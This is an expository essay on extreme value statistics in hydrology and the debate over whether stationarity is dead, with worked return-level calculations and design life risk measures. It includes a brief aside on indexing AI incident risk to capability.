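# Non-stationary extreme value analysis in hydrology, and whether AI incident risk could be indexed to capability

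## Extreme value statistics and the 2008 claim that stationarity is dead

Extreme value analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values of a process, such as the highest flood in a century. Hydrologists and engineers use it to estimate the chance of floods, storms and sea levels beyond anything on record, and to decide how large to build dams, bridges and sea walls. For most of the method's history, they assumed stationarity, meaning that past and future floods come from the same probability distribution. In 2008 seven hydrologists declared stationarity dead because of climate change. Researchers already had non-stationary models, whose parameters change with time or with a measured variable such as global temperature, and have argued since then over whether these models predict better than stationary ones.

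Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, gives the example of a sea wall that must withstand every sea level of the next 100 years, when the local tide record covers only ten. Designing the wall requires extrapolating from that record. Coles concedes that extrapolation is easy to criticize, since it assumes that the process behind high water behaves smoothly beyond the observed range, but he argues that nobody has offered a more credible method.

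Public policy depends on the same kind of estimate. In the 1960s the US government based its National Flood Insurance Program on the flood with a 1 per cent chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year (its annual exceedance probability). This seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and overregulating it, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) poster *100-Year flood* (2010). The name "100-year flood" confuses people, who tend to think such floods come on a schedule. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house in the 100-year floodplain has a 26 per cent chance of flooding at least once. The calculation in USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* combines thirty separate 1 per cent chances (1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26).

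### From annual maxima to a return level

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate the chance of a huge flood without fitting a distribution F to all the daily flows. It supplies a family of distributions for the maximum flow itself, much as the central limit theorem supplies the normal distribution for averages. If F were used instead, and the days were independent, the chance that none of n days exceeds a level z would be F(z)^n. Gilleland and Katz (2016) point out in *extRemes 2.0*, their guide to a widely used software package, that small errors in F often become large errors in F^n.

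The reasoning behind the family is short. The largest flood in ten years is also the largest of ten annual maxima. So if the maxima of longer and longer blocks, suitably shifted and rescaled, settle down to some limiting distribution, that distribution must keep its form when one takes maxima of maxima. Only one family has this property, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

G(z) = exp{ −(1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) }

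Here G(z) is the probability that the year's largest value is no greater than z, and the formula applies wherever 1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ is positive. The location μ shifts the distribution, and the scale σ, which is always positive, stretches it. The shape ξ determines how the upper tail behaves. If ξ > 0, the distribution has no upper limit, and the chance of a very large event falls off slowly, as a power of its size. If ξ < 0, the distribution has a finite maximum at μ − σ/ξ. If ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp{−exp(−(z − μ)/σ)}, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail falls off exponentially.

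Engineers usually want the formula the other way round: they choose a probability and ask for the level. Let p be the annual exceedance probability and set G(z) = 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives (1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = −ln(1 − p), and solving for z gives the return level:

z = μ + (σ/ξ) × { (−ln(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1 }

In a stationary model the return period is 1/p, so the 100-year level is the one with p = 0.01. Suppose a river's annual peak flow has location 100 m³/s, scale 30 m³/s and shape 0.1. Raising −ln(0.99), which is about 0.01005, to the power −0.1 gives 1.584. The 100-year level is therefore 100 + (30/0.1) × (1.584 − 1), or about 275 m³/s.

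Changing only the shape shows how much of the answer depends on it:

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 160 | 211 | 250 |
| 0 | 168 | 238 | 307 |
| 0.1 | 176 | 275 | 399 |
| 0.2 | 185 | 326 | 547 |

Most gauges have only a few decades of data, which cover the 10-year level well. The four rivers are hard to tell apart at that level, but at the 1,000-year level the highest figure is more than double the lowest. In *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis*, White, Blanton and colleagues (2026) analysed 34 to 43 annual maxima from each of 29 US tide gauges and found that records of this length leave the shape at a single site very uncertain. Even the estimate of the 1 per cent flood can be imprecise. For the Big Piney River, USGS gives a 90 per cent range from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second.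 Such ranges also assume that the model is correct. Coles advises treating them as lower bounds on the real uncertainty, because no one can check the model at unobserved levels.

Annual maxima also waste data. The second-largest flood of a wet year may be bigger than the largest of a dry one, and the method throws it away. The alternative is to keep every event above a high threshold u and to model the amounts by which events exceed it. For large u these excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD):

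H(x) = 1 − (1 + ξ(x − u)/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ), for x above u

H(x) is the probability that an event that passes the threshold goes no higher than x. The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution for the same river, and the scale for a threshold u is σᵤ = σ + ξ(u − μ). The GPD describes only the size of the excesses, so calculating a return level also requires their frequency. If λ is the average number of exceedances per year, the level that events pass on average once in T years is u + (σᵤ/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1). For the river above, a threshold of 150 gives σᵤ = 35 and λ ≈ 0.214, or roughly one exceedance every five years, and the 100-year level is again about 275.

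The agreement is exact only in theory. In practice the analyst has to choose the threshold. A low one includes ordinary events that the GPD does not fit, while a high one leaves too few events for a reliable estimate. High flows also tend to last several days, so analysts commonly group them and count only the peak of each group.

### Stationarity, and how a covariate enters the model

Everything so far assumes that μ, σ and ξ are the same every year, an assumption called stationarity. *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) defines a stationary process as one whose statistical properties, including its mean, variance and correlations, stay fixed. A stationary river still has floods and droughts, and it can have whole wet decades. Routine practice relies on this assumption. British engineers use the Flood Estimation Handbook, whose methods treat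 each annual maximum as independent of the others and drawn from the same distribution, according to *Development of interim national guidance on non stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation*. If the distribution has changed, engineers may spend too much or too little on flood defences.

Coles had already questioned in 2001 how anyone could estimate the sea levels of the next 1,000 years without knowing how the climate will change. A "1000-year return level" is meaningful only if conditions stay as they are, so he preferred to speak of levels that have a low probability of being exceeded in a given year under current conditions.

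The standard remedy is to let a parameter depend on something. The simplest version replaces the fixed location with a straight line in time, μ = a + b × year. A covariate, meaning a measured variable on which the parameter depends, can take the place of the year:

μ = a + b × temperature

The scale can vary too, usually through its logarithm so that it stays positive. Modellers mostly keep the shape constant, because it is hard to estimate even then.

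To fit such a model, one looks for the values of a, b, σ and ξ that make the observed maxima most probable. This is maximum likelihood. If zₜ is the maximum in year t and xₜ the covariate in that year, write yₜ = 1 + ξ(zₜ − a − b·xₜ)/σ. A computer then searches for the parameters that maximise

ℓ = −Σ { ln σ + (1 + 1/ξ) ln yₜ + yₜ^(−1/ξ) }

where the sum runs over all years. A model with the extra parameter b always fits at least as well as one without it, so the test is whether it fits better by more than luck would explain. Twice the gain in ℓ should exceed about 3.8 for one added parameter at the usual 5 per cent level. For the annual maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia, Coles found that a linear trend raised ℓ from 4.34 to 4.37. Twice the gain is 0.06, and he kept the stationary model.

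The result was different at Fremantle, on Australia's west coast. From 86 annual maxima beginning in 1897, Coles estimated that the location parameter rose by about 2 millimetres a year. High sea levels there also tended to come in years with a high Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of the Pacific pressure pattern linked to El Niño. A covariate that drifts over the decades will seem to explain anything else that drifts, so Coles put the year and the index into the model together. The trend stayed at about 2 millimetres a year, and each unit of the index added about 5.5 centimetres, with a standard error of 2 centimetres, so the index explained variation that the trend did not. The data could separate the two effects only because the index also varied from year to year.

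Suppose now that the river's location is 100 at today's temperature and rises by 10 per degree of warming. After one degree the level with a 1 per cent annual exceedance probability is 285, and the chance of passing the old level of 275 has gone from 1 to about 1.2 per cent. If the scale also grows by a tenth, the new level is 303 and the chance of passing 275 is about 1.7 per cent. A return level from such a model is incomplete until one states the conditions it belongs to. White and colleagues, who found significant upward trends at 19 of their 29 gauges, report levels "under year-2000 conditions" for this reason. (What a return period can mean when the probability drifts from year to year is a separate mathematical problem.)

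The theory supports these models less than the formulas suggest. The argument that leads to the GEV distribution assumes a process whose distribution does not change over time, and Coles is explicit that no comparable general theory exists for non-stationary processes. Statisticians use the GEV formula as a template and choose the form of a + b × temperature on other grounds, and a bad choice can give absurd results outside the data. For the fastest women's 1500-metre time of each year, Coles found that a quadratic trend fitted better than a straight line. But a quadratic eventually reverses direction, and this one implied that runners had been getting slower since about 1984, which he did not believe. The same data gave a shape parameter of −0.47 with no trend in the model and −0.18 with the quadratic trend. These estimates are uncertain enough that the gap may be partly noise, but in general,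 as Coles warns, a mistake about the trend can distort the estimate of the tail.

### What Milly and his co-authors argued

*Stationarity is dead*, published in *Science* on 1 February 2008 by Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, attacked stationarity, the idea that natural systems fluctuate within "an unchanging envelope of variability". It was addressed to the people who plan water systems, on which the world was then spending more than $500 billion a year. Planners who assume stationarity accept that their estimates contain errors, but they expect more years of data, better estimators or traces of ancient floods to reduce them. If the distribution itself is changing, that expectation fails because a longer record mixes years that belong to different distributions.

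The seven hydrologists granted that stationarity had never been quite true. Dams, drainage and changes in land use alter rivers, and the climate has slow natural swings. Planners could adjust for known works in a river basin and generally judged the natural swings small enough to ignore. The hydrologists also called some earlier objections to dropping the assumption sensible: the water cycle had not clearly left its natural range, allowances for short records gave some protection against small changes, and climate projections had not been credible.

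"Stationarity Is Dead: Whither Water Management?" argued that the situation had changed by 2008. Warmer air holds and carries more water vapour, which increases precipitation where the flows of vapour converge. The dry subtropical zone appeared to be spreading towards the poles, cutting runoff in some regions. Recent work had shown that climate models could reproduce past changes in runoff. The worldwide pattern of trends in annual streamflow matched the modelled response to climate forcing and was unlikely to have come from natural variability alone. The paper mapped the median projection of 12 models for the middle of the century relative to 1900–1970, colouring only countries and smaller units where at least eight models agreed on the direction of change. It argued that the old conditions were unlikely to return, even with strong cuts in emissions, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere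 for a long time and the oceans warm slowly.

Most of this evidence concerns annual river flow. The evidence on floods was weaker, and "Stationarity Is Dead" acknowledged that attempts to detect a recent change in global flood frequency had been equivocal. For extremes, it relied on physical reasoning and studies of ancient floods, which suggested that small changes in mean climate might produce large changes in the tail of the distribution.

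"Stationarity Is Dead" proposed switching to non-stationary probability models, with parameters estimated from gauge records, evidence of ancient floods, and the projections of many climate models under many emission scenarios. Planners could then weigh costs, risks and benefits much as before, using distributions that change over the life of a dam. The paper also called for finer-grained climate simulations of the next 25 to 50 years, retraining for engineers, and gauges that stay in one place, since moving them makes sense only under stationarity. It did not name a particular model or covariate.

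Critics objected that the 2008 paper had misused the word "stationarity" and that a short record can make a stationary process look like a changing one. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) replied in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, explaining their meaning with the formula Z = a + bz. Streamflow Z changes because a and b change over time, while the random part z can remain stationary. They added that a river's history would not be enough to estimate such a model, and that no one had yet found a suitable successor to stationarity.

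A GEV model with a covariate has the same structure, but it assumes that the link between temperature and floods and the shape of the tail stay constant, rather than the distribution of floods itself. Whether that assumption is an improvement depends on the covariate. Slater and colleagues see value in non-stationary methods mainly where change has a physically plausible and predictable driver. A well-chosen covariate might restore the ability to extrapolate from past extremes to future ones. People now ask whether one could do this for AI incidents, because AI systems change so quickly that last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's worst one. If the severity of the worst incidents depends on how capable the systems are, a measure of capability might serve as the covariate, as temperature is supposed to for floods.

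## Conceptual arguments over whether stationarity can be dead

In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) report searching Google Scholar in March 2014 and finding 1,350 papers containing the phrase "Stationarity is dead" and one containing "Stationarity is alive". They suspected that most of the 1,350 had copied a mistake. In *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) also argued that stationarity could not die and called it "immortal". The dispute is partly about terminology, but it also bears on how high to build a flood wall.

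### Rivers, models and the word "stationary"

Andrey Kolmogorov and Aleksandr Khinchin formally defined stationarity in the 1930s as a property of a stochastic process, a family of random variables with one for each moment in time. The process is stationary if the joint distribution of its values at any times t₁, …, tₙ stays the same when every time shifts by the same amount τ. A river has a single history and no joint distribution. Hydrologists can represent it with many different processes, some stationary and some not. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari therefore argue that a river is neither stationary nor non-stationary, and that declaring stationarity dead confuses a model with the world.

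They are right that stationarity is a property of models, but that doesn't settle whether stationary models are any good. Milly and colleagues gave the same formal definition in their 2015 reply, and the 2008 claim can easily be restated as the claim that a model that gives annual streamflow the same distribution in 1950 and 2050 will predict badly.

In a non-stationary process, at least one statistic, such as the mean, is a function of time, and Montanari and Koutsoyiannis insist that this function must be deterministic. If nobody can predict the change in deterministic terms, they argue, the changing quantity should be treated as random, which makes the model stationary again. They illustrate this with random noise whose mean also varies at random. If the noise has standard deviation σ₁ and the mean has standard deviation σ₂, the combined process has a constant mean and a constant standard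 deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Uncertainty about the mean therefore widens the distribution by the same amount every year.

The example works only because the mean takes a new value each year from one fixed distribution. Suppose instead that a river's annual peaks have a standard deviation of 40 m³/s around a mean that drifts at a constant but unknown rate. The drift is equally likely to be upward or downward, so no one can predict even its direction, and the rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 m³/s per year. The variance of the peak t years from now is then 40² + (0.5t)², so the standard deviation grows from 40 m³/s today to about 47 m³/s in fifty years. This model is non-stationary by the formal definition, because its variance is a known function of time. *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* does include the necessary condition that the random change must itself be stationary, but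 the short version of the rule, that unpredictable change always leads to a stationary model, omits it.

Stationarity is called "immortal" because every model, however well it describes change, leaves some scatter unexplained, and one has to assume that this scatter will behave in the future as it did in the past. *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* (Matalas, 2012) had similarly argued that a time series can contain both a trend and a stationary random part, so finding a trend does not rule out a stationary part. Milly and colleagues agreed, since their own formula Z = a + bz has such a part, z. But they had declared the death of stationarity for Z, the streamflow that planners deal with, and they called the remaining disagreement "a matter of semantics".

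Engineers build for Z rather than for the residual, so a stationary residual does not make the critics right in practice. In the previous section's example, warming raised the chance of passing the old 100-year level to as much as 1.7 per cent, although the distribution of the standardised residual did not change.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari also argue that assuming non-stationarity "forbids inference from data", which would make non-stationary models almost useless. Learning a process's true average from one long record requires the process to be ergodic, meaning that averages over time converge on the true average, and they say a non-stationary process is not ergodic. This argument rules out too much, since Coles estimated a trend at Fremantle from a single tide record. He could do so because he assumed that the scatter around the trend was stationary, and the critics' own point about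 residuals explains why that makes inference possible. Such inference fails only when the form of the trend is wrong or the trend stops, and those are risks to weigh case by case.

### Long-term persistence and the Nile

The critics' better argument rests on data rather than definitions. In 1951 Harold Edwin Hurst, a hydrologist working on how much reservoir storage the Nile needed, published a study of about 900 annual series of river flows, rainfall and lake levels. Storage depends on how long dry spells last as well as on how dry each year is. For each series, Hurst kept a running total of the departures from the mean and measured the range between its highest and lowest values. If the years are independent, this range divided by the standard deviation should grow like the square root of the record's length, or n^0.5. In Hurst's data the exponent averaged about 0.73. High years tended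 to follow high years, and low years to follow low ones, over much longer stretches than chance would produce.

This clustering is long-term persistence, and the exponent is now called the Hurst coefficient, H. Its effect is easiest to see in averages. If single years have standard deviation σ, the average of k years has standard deviation

σ(k) = σ × k^(H − 1)

For independent years H is 0.5, and the formula reduces to the familiar σ/√k. Koutsoyiannis (2011), in *Hurst-Kolmogorov dynamics and uncertainty*, applied it to the longest instrumental record, 663 annual minimum levels of the Nile from the seventh to the thirteenth century. The levels were read at the Nilometer, a gauge near Cairo. He estimated H at 0.89, which means that 30-year averages vary about 69 per cent as much as single years (30^−0.11), compared with 18 per cent if years were independent. From about 680 to 780 the minimum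 level fell, with a cluster of very low years in the last two decades. A hundred years of data would have shown a convincing decline in 780, but the level then recovered.

Persistence also makes long records less informative than they look. A mean estimated from n persistent years is as uncertain as one estimated from n^(2 − 2H) independent years. For H = 0.9, a century of data gives about as much information about the mean as two and a half independent years.

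Koutsoyiannis built a stationary process that looks non-stationary over short periods. He drew a level from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, kept it for a random time averaging 50 steps, then drew a new level and repeated the process. He then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. In his first 100 steps, the local average jumps from 1.8 to 3.5 at step 70. (A level of 3.5 is unusual, since it is three standard deviations from the mean, but smaller jumps would make the same point.) Most analysts would see a break in the series and fit separate means before and after it. Over 1,000 steps, however, the jump is one of many, and the rule that generates them never changes.

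The choice of model then determines how uncertain the future looks. A model that treats the sequence of levels as known leaves only the noise uncertain, with a variance of 0.04, whereas one that treats the levels as random leaves the whole variance of the series, 0.38, which is almost ten times as large. The critics therefore say that an unjustified claim of non-stationarity makes people overconfident, because it treats variation as explained by a fitted trend or break that cannot predict it.

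Koutsoyiannis's practical case was the water supply of Athens. Runoff in the Boeoticos Kephisos, one of the rivers that supply the city, had been declining for most of the century when a seven-year drought began in 1988 and cut it to 44 per cent of its earlier average. If years were independent, a ten-year average as low as the worst on record should occur about once in 100,000 years. With persistence, and H estimated at 0.79, it should occur once in 270 years. If the downward trend were extended instead, the river would disappear by 2050, which he considered absurd. The 270-year figure deserves some caution because he estimated H from a record that included the drought. An unusual drought raises the estimate of persistence, which makes the drought look less unusual. But 100,000 years is still hard to believe, and the longer Nile record gives independent reason to expect such runs.

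Stationary processes with long memory can produce short records that look non-stationary. Matalas complained that hydrologists had known this for more than four decades, yet hardly anyone had brought it into the debate. Robert Hirsch, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, accepted much of the difficulty in *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (2011), writing that persistence and trend are hard to tell apart. He also warned that existing methods give more insight into changes in the mean than in the tails, although the tails matter greatly to water managers.

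### Whether persistence can explain a change with a known cause

Timothy Cohn and Harry Lins, both of the USGS, took the argument from persistence furthest. In *Nature's style* (2005), they tested the warming of the northern hemisphere between 1856 and 2002. Every version of their test put the trend near 0.005 °C a year, but the p-value, the probability of a trend at least that large arising if there were no real one, depended on the model. It was about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ if the model treated the years as independent and about 7 per cent if it allowed both short-term and long-term persistence. Simulation studies have since measured how badly ordinary trend tests fail on persistent data. Cohn and Lins asked whether the warming could be natural and thought that "the answer might be yes".

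The calculation does not support so strong a conclusion. The test compares a model that has a trend with one that has no trend and must explain all the warming through persistence. If greenhouse gases caused the warming, their effect inflates the estimate of natural variability that the test uses to judge the warming. A p-value of 7 per cent means that this temperature series alone cannot separate the two explanations. The case for a greenhouse cause also rests on the physics of how the gases trap heat.

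Persistence describes how a series varies, not why, and very different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Koutsoyiannis points out that his artificial series has no memory, only levels that shift from time to time. Nobody attributes a drop in flow downstream of a new dam to persistence, even though the Nile record contains similar drops, because the cause is known. Persistence does show how large the natural swings on top of any forced change are, and these swings can hide a trend as easily as imitate one.

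Milly and colleagues based their reply on this last possibility. They granted that, if one allows for persistence, observations alone will rarely overturn the assumption of stationarity, and they cited *Stationarity is undead*, by Serinaldi and Kilsby, on the difficulty of identifying climate effects from records. But they thought that thermodynamics already gives reason to expect a trend in the water cycle, and in that case the error to worry about is missing a trend that exists (a type II error). Dams and flood walls last for decades, and the effects of warming are growing, so a change too small to detect today may matter within the life of the structure. This also answers Matalas's remark that no trend can continue for ever, because a trend that ends in 2100 still matters to someone designing a dam for the years before then.

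### Whether greenhouse forcing is predictable enough

Both sides accept non-stationary models in some cases. If engineers know how a city has spread across a river basin, or when a dam will open, they can calculate the effect on flow. Even then, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari usually prefer to adjust the old data and fit a stationary model to the adjusted record, which they call "stationarizing". For a dam, this means working out what past flows would have been had the dam existed.

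The question, then, is whether greenhouse forcing resembles a dam. Koutsoyiannis sets three conditions for a non-stationary model: a causal relationship, a quantitative model of the change as a function of time, and assurance that the model will hold in the future. He thinks climate models don't meet these conditions. When he tried three climate models for the Boeoticos Kephisos, each under two scenarios, the raw output differed so much from the observed record that he had to adjust it to match the latest 30-year average. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2014) added in *Risks from dismissing stationarity* that observations had not yet verified recent hydroclimatic projections.

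Milly and colleagues described climate projections as "samples of possible futures", subject to error and dependent on assumed emissions, and they called the models uncertain and insufficiently tested. But they rejected the standard set by Montanari and Koutsoyiannis, who had made reliable projections a condition for less biased estimates. No model is perfectly reliable, even for the effects of urbanisation, and a poor model of a process does not justify planning as if the process did not exist. In a non-stationary model, the climate term can have its own random part to represent errors in the projections.

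This position has a weakness that the reply nearly states. Hydrologists trust their methods for dams and cities because they have tried them in many river basins and checked them against past data. Milly and colleagues acknowledged that nothing comparable exists for greenhouse warming, since there is only one globe and the experiment is still running. They pronounced stationarity dead because of the scale and novelty of the change, which also explain why no one has a tested replacement.

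However, the critics' fallback is less stationary than it sounds. In the absence of credible predictions, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari recommend "admitting stationarity (and larger uncertainty)". Milly and colleagues asked what the uncertainty would be larger than. If it is to be larger in the coming decades than the historical record implies, the variance has changed over time, and the model is non-stationary by everyone's definition. The critics can partly answer that uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon even in a persistent stationary model, because this year's flow is a better predictor of next year's flow than of the flow in 2075. But in the usual Gaussian version, uncertainty stops growing when it reaches the overall variance of the process, which hydrologists estimate from the past. Accounting for persistence can correct an estimate that was too small, but it cannot allow for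 a disturbance that the past did not contain.

### What an engineer loses by each error

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis treat the choice between stationary and non-stationary models as an ordinary problem of model selection. A stationary model is biased if conditions change. A non-stationary model has more parameters, so its estimates vary more, and it can also be biased if its projections are wrong. Suppose the 100-year level at a bridge will rise by 10 m³/s, and a fitted trend can estimate the rise without bias but with a standard error of 25 m³/s. Other things being equal, ignoring the rise adds 10² = 100 to the mean squared error, and estimating it adds 25² = 625, so the stationary model is better even though its assumption is false. If the true rise is 40 m³/s, ignoring it adds 1,600, so the trend model is better.

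Milly and colleagues agreed that extra parameters increase the variance, but asked whether engineers should leave out the uncertainty from climate change because it is hard to quantify. Squared error penalizes a wall that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. But a wall that is too high wastes money, while one that is too low may lead to deaths, which is a reason to build in a margin whether or not the model is stationary. The critics worry that a fitted trend could make this margin look unnecessary, and Milly and colleagues have the same worry about a stationary model.

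Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, favored the simpler model. Because of persistence, and because conclusions about a process depend on arbitrary choices of which years to sample, they suggested that "humility may be more important than physics", and that a simple model with well-understood flaws may be preferable to a sophisticated one whose match to reality is uncertain. That is good advice where the flaws are well understood. They are partly understood for natural swings, because the Nile record shows how large such swings can be over six centuries. But no gauge record of similar length covers a rapid rise in greenhouse gases, so the size of the simple model's error under such a rise is also unknown.

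## Mathematical results on return periods and design risk when probabilities drift

Even when hydrologists agree that a river's floods are getting worse, and at what rate, they still have to decide what to tell an engineer. In a stationary model this is easy. If the chance of exceeding 275 m³/s is 1 per cent every year, the average wait for such a flood is 100 years, a century contains one such year on average, and the chance of at least one in any 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. The phrase "100-year flood" covers all three statements because they all follow from one constant probability. If the probability changes from year to year, one of these statements no longer implies the others.

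Suppose the river from the earlier sections keeps its scale of 30 and shape of 0.1, but its location rises by 1 m³/s a year, from 100 today to 150 in year 50. (Whether a short gauge record could reveal such a trend is a separate question.) The chance pₜ that the annual peak in year t exceeds 275 m³/s is then 1.2 per cent in year 10, 1.9 per cent in year 30 and 3.0 per cent in year 50.

| Quantity | Constant p | Rising location | Years one must forecast |
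|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p in year 50 | 100 years | 33 years | year 50 only |
| Expected wait for the first exceedance | 100 years | 44 years | all future years |
| Period with one expected exceedance | 100 years | 53 years | until the sum of the pₜ reaches one |
| Chance of at least one exceedance in 50 years | 39% | 60% | the 50 years |
| Level with a 5% chance of exceedance in 50 years | 397 m³/s | 424 m³/s | the 50 years |

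### The expected wait

The return period began as an average waiting time, and that definition still makes sense when p drifts. Olsen, Lambert and Haimes proposed using it in this way in 1998. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, gave hydrologists the formula most of them now cite:

T = Σ t × pₜ × (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

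The product is the chance that the river gets through the first t − 1 years without passing the level, and pₜ is the chance that it passes the level in year t. The sum is therefore the average date of the first exceedance. An equivalent form is easier to compute:

T = 1 + Σ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₓ), summed over x = 1, 2, 3, …

With constant p, both reduce to 1/p. For the drifting river they give 44 years.

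Both sums run to infinity, so the answer depends on what happens long after the structure has gone. If the drift stops after year 50 and the location stays at 150, the expected wait becomes 49 years. If a new dam instead brings the location back to 100 in year 51, the expected wait becomes 75 years. The first 50 years, including the 60 per cent chance of a flood during them, are identical in all three cases.

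The effect is larger for rarer events, because more of the wait falls outside the design life. In *Design Life Level*, Rootzén and Katz (2013) considered a hypothetical dike where the location and scale parameters of the highest annual water level both grow each year by 0.2 per cent of their starting values. They chose a water level with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded between 2015 and 2064. The expected wait until the water exceeds that level is 251 years if the trend continues for ever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, but the difference doesn't matter for a dike designed to last until 2064.

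A falling trend can make the average waiting time useless as a measure of risk. If the river's location parameter fell by 1 m³/s a year forever, the expected number of future years with a flow above 275 m³/s would be only about 0.5. There would be a 59 per cent chance that the river never exceeded that level again, so the average wait would be infinite. The chance of a flood above that level in the next 50 years would still be a usable measure, at about 27 per cent.

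In practice, a computer also has to cut the infinite sum off somewhere. In *Return period analysis of weakly non-stationary processes with trends*, Calvani and Perona (2026) proposed using 1/*p* for the current year instead when the drift is slow. They count the drift as slow if 1/*p* changes by no more than *a* years per year, where *a* is a small number chosen by the analyst. For the best parameters they tested, the error was about 5 per cent.

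If 1/p starts at T years and falls by a years every year, the waiting-time formula gives an expected wait of about T/(1 + a), so 1/p overstates the wait by a fraction a. Keeping the error within 5 per cent therefore requires the return period to shorten by no more than one year every twenty. For the drifting river, it shortens by about two years in the first year, and 1/p gives 100 years when the expected wait is 44. The 1/p shortcut suits rivers where the drift hardly matters over the period of interest.

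### The expected number of exceedances

Parey and colleagues, who studied extreme temperatures in France, took a different route in 2007. They defined the 100-year level as the one that the temperature should reach or exceed once, on average, in the next 100 years. With annual maxima, the N-year level is the one for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N = 1

This requires a forecast for only N years. One can also fix the level and find how long the sum takes to reach one. For 275 m³/s on the drifting river, the sum is 0.91 after 50 years and passes one in the 53rd year.

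Rootzén and Katz object that the definition also fixes the risk of an exceedance within the return period. If the years are independent and each pₜ is small, the chance of no exceedance in N years is close to exp(−(p₁ + … + p_N)). When the sum is one, this is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one exceedance is always about 63 per cent, which may be tolerable for a culvert but not for a dam above a town.

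The objection is to choosing one expected exceedance, not to counting exceedances. An engineer could choose the level with 0.05 expected exceedances in 50 years, which has a 4.9 per cent chance of being exceeded at least once in that time. This is very nearly the quantity Rootzén and Katz recommend.

### Risk over a design life

The chance of at least one exceedance during a design life of N years is

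R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

Hydrologists already used this "risk of failure" with constant p, and the formula means the same thing when p drifts. It uses only the years in which the structure will stand. For the drifting river, the risk of passing 275 in 50 years is 60 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in the stationary model. The risk is 29 per cent for the first 25 years and 44 per cent for the next 25. Rootzén and Katz suggest plotting the annual probabilities alongside the total so that readers can see when the risk is highest.

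In their main proposal, the engineer chooses the design life and an acceptable risk, then solves the formula for the level. This design life level is the value that the largest event of the whole period has only that chance of exceeding. For 50 years and a 5 per cent risk, a stationary model of the river gives 397 m³/s, which is its 975-year level. Including the drift raises the design life level to 424 m³/s.

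A design life level must be stated with the dates it covers. For the hypothetical dike, the level with a 5 per cent risk is 11.5 metres for 2015–2064 and 12.6 metres for 2065–2114. Two dikes with the same lifetime and acceptable risk therefore need different heights if they serve different periods, so a single "975-year level" cannot describe both.

A limit on total risk may allow a high risk in the last few years. Rootzén and Katz therefore describe a variant, the minimax design life level, which limits the probability in the worst single year. If that limit is 1 per cent, the wall on the drifting river must hold 325 m³/s, because year 50 is the worst year and its distribution has shifted by 50 m³/s. The risk over the full 50 years is then about 27 per cent. The worst year would matter more than the 50-year total to someone who moves in behind the wall in its last decade.

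The design life level doesn't depend on what happens after the design life ends, but it still requires a forecast up to then, which may be unreliable. For Manjimup in Western Australia, where winters have been getting drier, Rootzén and Katz fitted a falling trend to the largest daily winter rainfall of each year from 1930 to 2004. They estimated that the largest daily rainfall of 2011–2060 has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 121 millimetres. The standard error was 36 millimetres, which doesn't account for the possibility that the trend isn't linear. Two trends that fit the past almost equally well can diverge within the design life.

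It also leaves the choice of 5 per cent open. Rootzén and Katz point out that finding the best value means weighing expected costs and benefits over the life of the structure. Reducing the dike's risk to 1 per cent would require 15.2 metres instead of 11.5, so this choice matters much more than the trend, which adds only 0.6 metres at 5 per cent risk.

### How quickly a 100-year flood becomes a common one

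Sometimes people want to know how a familiar flood will rank in a particular future year. Vogel, Yaindl and Walter (2011), in *Nonstationarity*, defined a recurrence reduction factor for this purpose. They assumed that the logarithm of the annual peak follows a normal distribution with a mean that rises by b a year and a standard deviation s that stays the same. A flood with return period T₀ today then has, after Δt years, the return period

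T_f = 1 / {1 − Φ(z₀ − bΔt/s)}

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z₀ is the number of standard deviations by which today's T₀-year flood lies above the mean. The trend reduces that number by bΔt/s.

In their example, b is 0.04 and the standard deviation of the peaks is 1.5 times their mean, which makes s equal to 1.086. On the log scale, the 100-year flood starts 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. Ten years of trend reduce this to 1.958, which makes it a 40-year flood. Over the same decade, floods of every return period grow by a factor of exp(0.4), or about 1.5, which Vogel and colleagues call the flood magnification factor.

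The same growth in floods shortens the return period more on a river whose peaks vary less. If the standard deviation of the peaks were only half their mean, s would be 0.472, and a magnification of 1.5 would turn the 100-year flood into a 14-year flood. The 100-year flood on such a river is closer in size to an ordinary flood, so a modest increase makes it much more frequent.

Vogel and colleagues applied the model to 14,893 US gauges whose flows were not recorded as regulated and found significant upward trends at 11 per cent of them. If there were no trends, their one-sided test would still find significant ones at about 5 per cent of gauges by chance. They calculated magnification factors only where the upward trend was significant, so the factors describe the worst-affected places rather than a typical US river. Many of the largest factors came from heavily built-up areas such as the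 north-eastern coast and the surroundings of Los Angeles and Chicago. They said that their trend model was meant to describe the past, and they did not advocate using it for prediction.

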